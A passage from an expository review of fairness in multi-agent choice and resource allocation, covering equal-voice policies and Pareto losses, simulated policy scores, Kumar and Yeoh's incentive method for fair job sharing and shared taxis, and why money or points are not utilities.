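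They compare this to two children in a car. One always gets the second-best seat, and the other alternates between the best seat, in front, and the worst. Their average satisfaction might be similar, but only the child who alternates ever sits in front.

In the running example, agent 1's favorite is A and agent 2's is C, so equal voice means choosing A half the time and C half the time. This gives the agents expected payoffs of 7 and 2. Choosing A a quarter of the time and B otherwise would give them 7 and 2.25, which is better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1. Equal voice can therefore violate Pareto efficiency. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they treat representation as valuable in itself, but agents who care only about their payoffs would have no reason to accept them.

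In 7,776 randomly generated problems with 2 to 10 agents, the losses were usually small. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Policy | Equal voice | Equality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Smallest inequality | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Highest total | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximin | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Highest product | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

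On average, equal voice reduced the total by 3% and maximin reduced it by 4%, while the product reduced it by almost nothing. These figures probably understate the conflict in harder cases, because the simulation drew every agent's rewards from the same distribution. No agent could systematically gain more than the others, whereas agent 1 can in the running example. The equality scores are also less impressive than they look, because they are based on squared differences. If two agents could have had equal rewards but ended up 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the score would still be 0.96.

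How much fairness reduces a group's total earnings also depends on how the group achieves it. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) considers four agents who share one job for 100 rounds. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per round, but earns nothing in a round spent handing it over. If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100. Handing it over as often as possible is fair but reduces the total to 50. If each agent instead holds the job for 24 rounds and then spends one round handing it over, the result is also fair, and they earn 24 each, for a total of 96.

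Kumar and Yeoh's method starts with programs that have already learned to estimate the long-term payoff of each action. A central controller adds a bonus for actions that would improve a chosen measure of fairness, and adjusts the bonus according to how much other agents would gain from the same resource. Without this adjustment, the agent holding the job would never give it up under alpha-fairness, because any gain to that agent counts as an improvement. The method came close to the total of 96 without planning the whole schedule in advance, but Kumar and Yeoh had to try many settings to find ones that worked.

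A badly designed correction can reduce both fairness and total utility. Kumar and Yeoh simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan and tested one version of an older method meant to even out the number of trips per driver. When they gave fairness a large weight, that version left drivers less equal than with no correction, while the new method still reduced the differences.

### Money and points are not utilities

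All these experiments give participants or programs amounts of something, such as dollars, minutes, fish or rewards between 0 and 1, and then add, multiply or compare those amounts. Treating the sum as total utility relies on the disputed assumption that a unit is worth the same to every recipient. It also assumes that each further unit is worth as much as the last.

This matters most for the results that seem to count against the sum. In the health survey, suppose the value of saving money is the square root of the amount saved. The unequal proposal is then worth about 1 + 10.05 + 10.05 = 21.1, and the equal one about 3 × 7.14 = 21.4. A utilitarian who believed this would choose the equal proposal and be counted as a supporter of the product. Moore and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also using benefits other than money, such as extra years of life. But people may also think that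 later years matter less, and the study did not ask whether they do.

Simulations avoid that problem because researchers set the rewards, but it returns when they use real preferences. Caiata and colleagues also tested their method on 50 real voters who had ranked four candidates. They had to choose the payoffs themselves, and gave every voter 0.9 for a first choice, 0.63 for a second, 0.37 for a third and 0.1 for a fourth. With these payoffs, equal voice achieved 90% of the highest total. If some voters cared much more than others about who won, the percentage could be quite different, even with the same rankings.

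This problem doesn't affect results that compare each agent only with itself, such as whether a swap of treasure leaves both pirates at least as well off. Equal voice requires even less information, since it depends only on which option each agent likes best.
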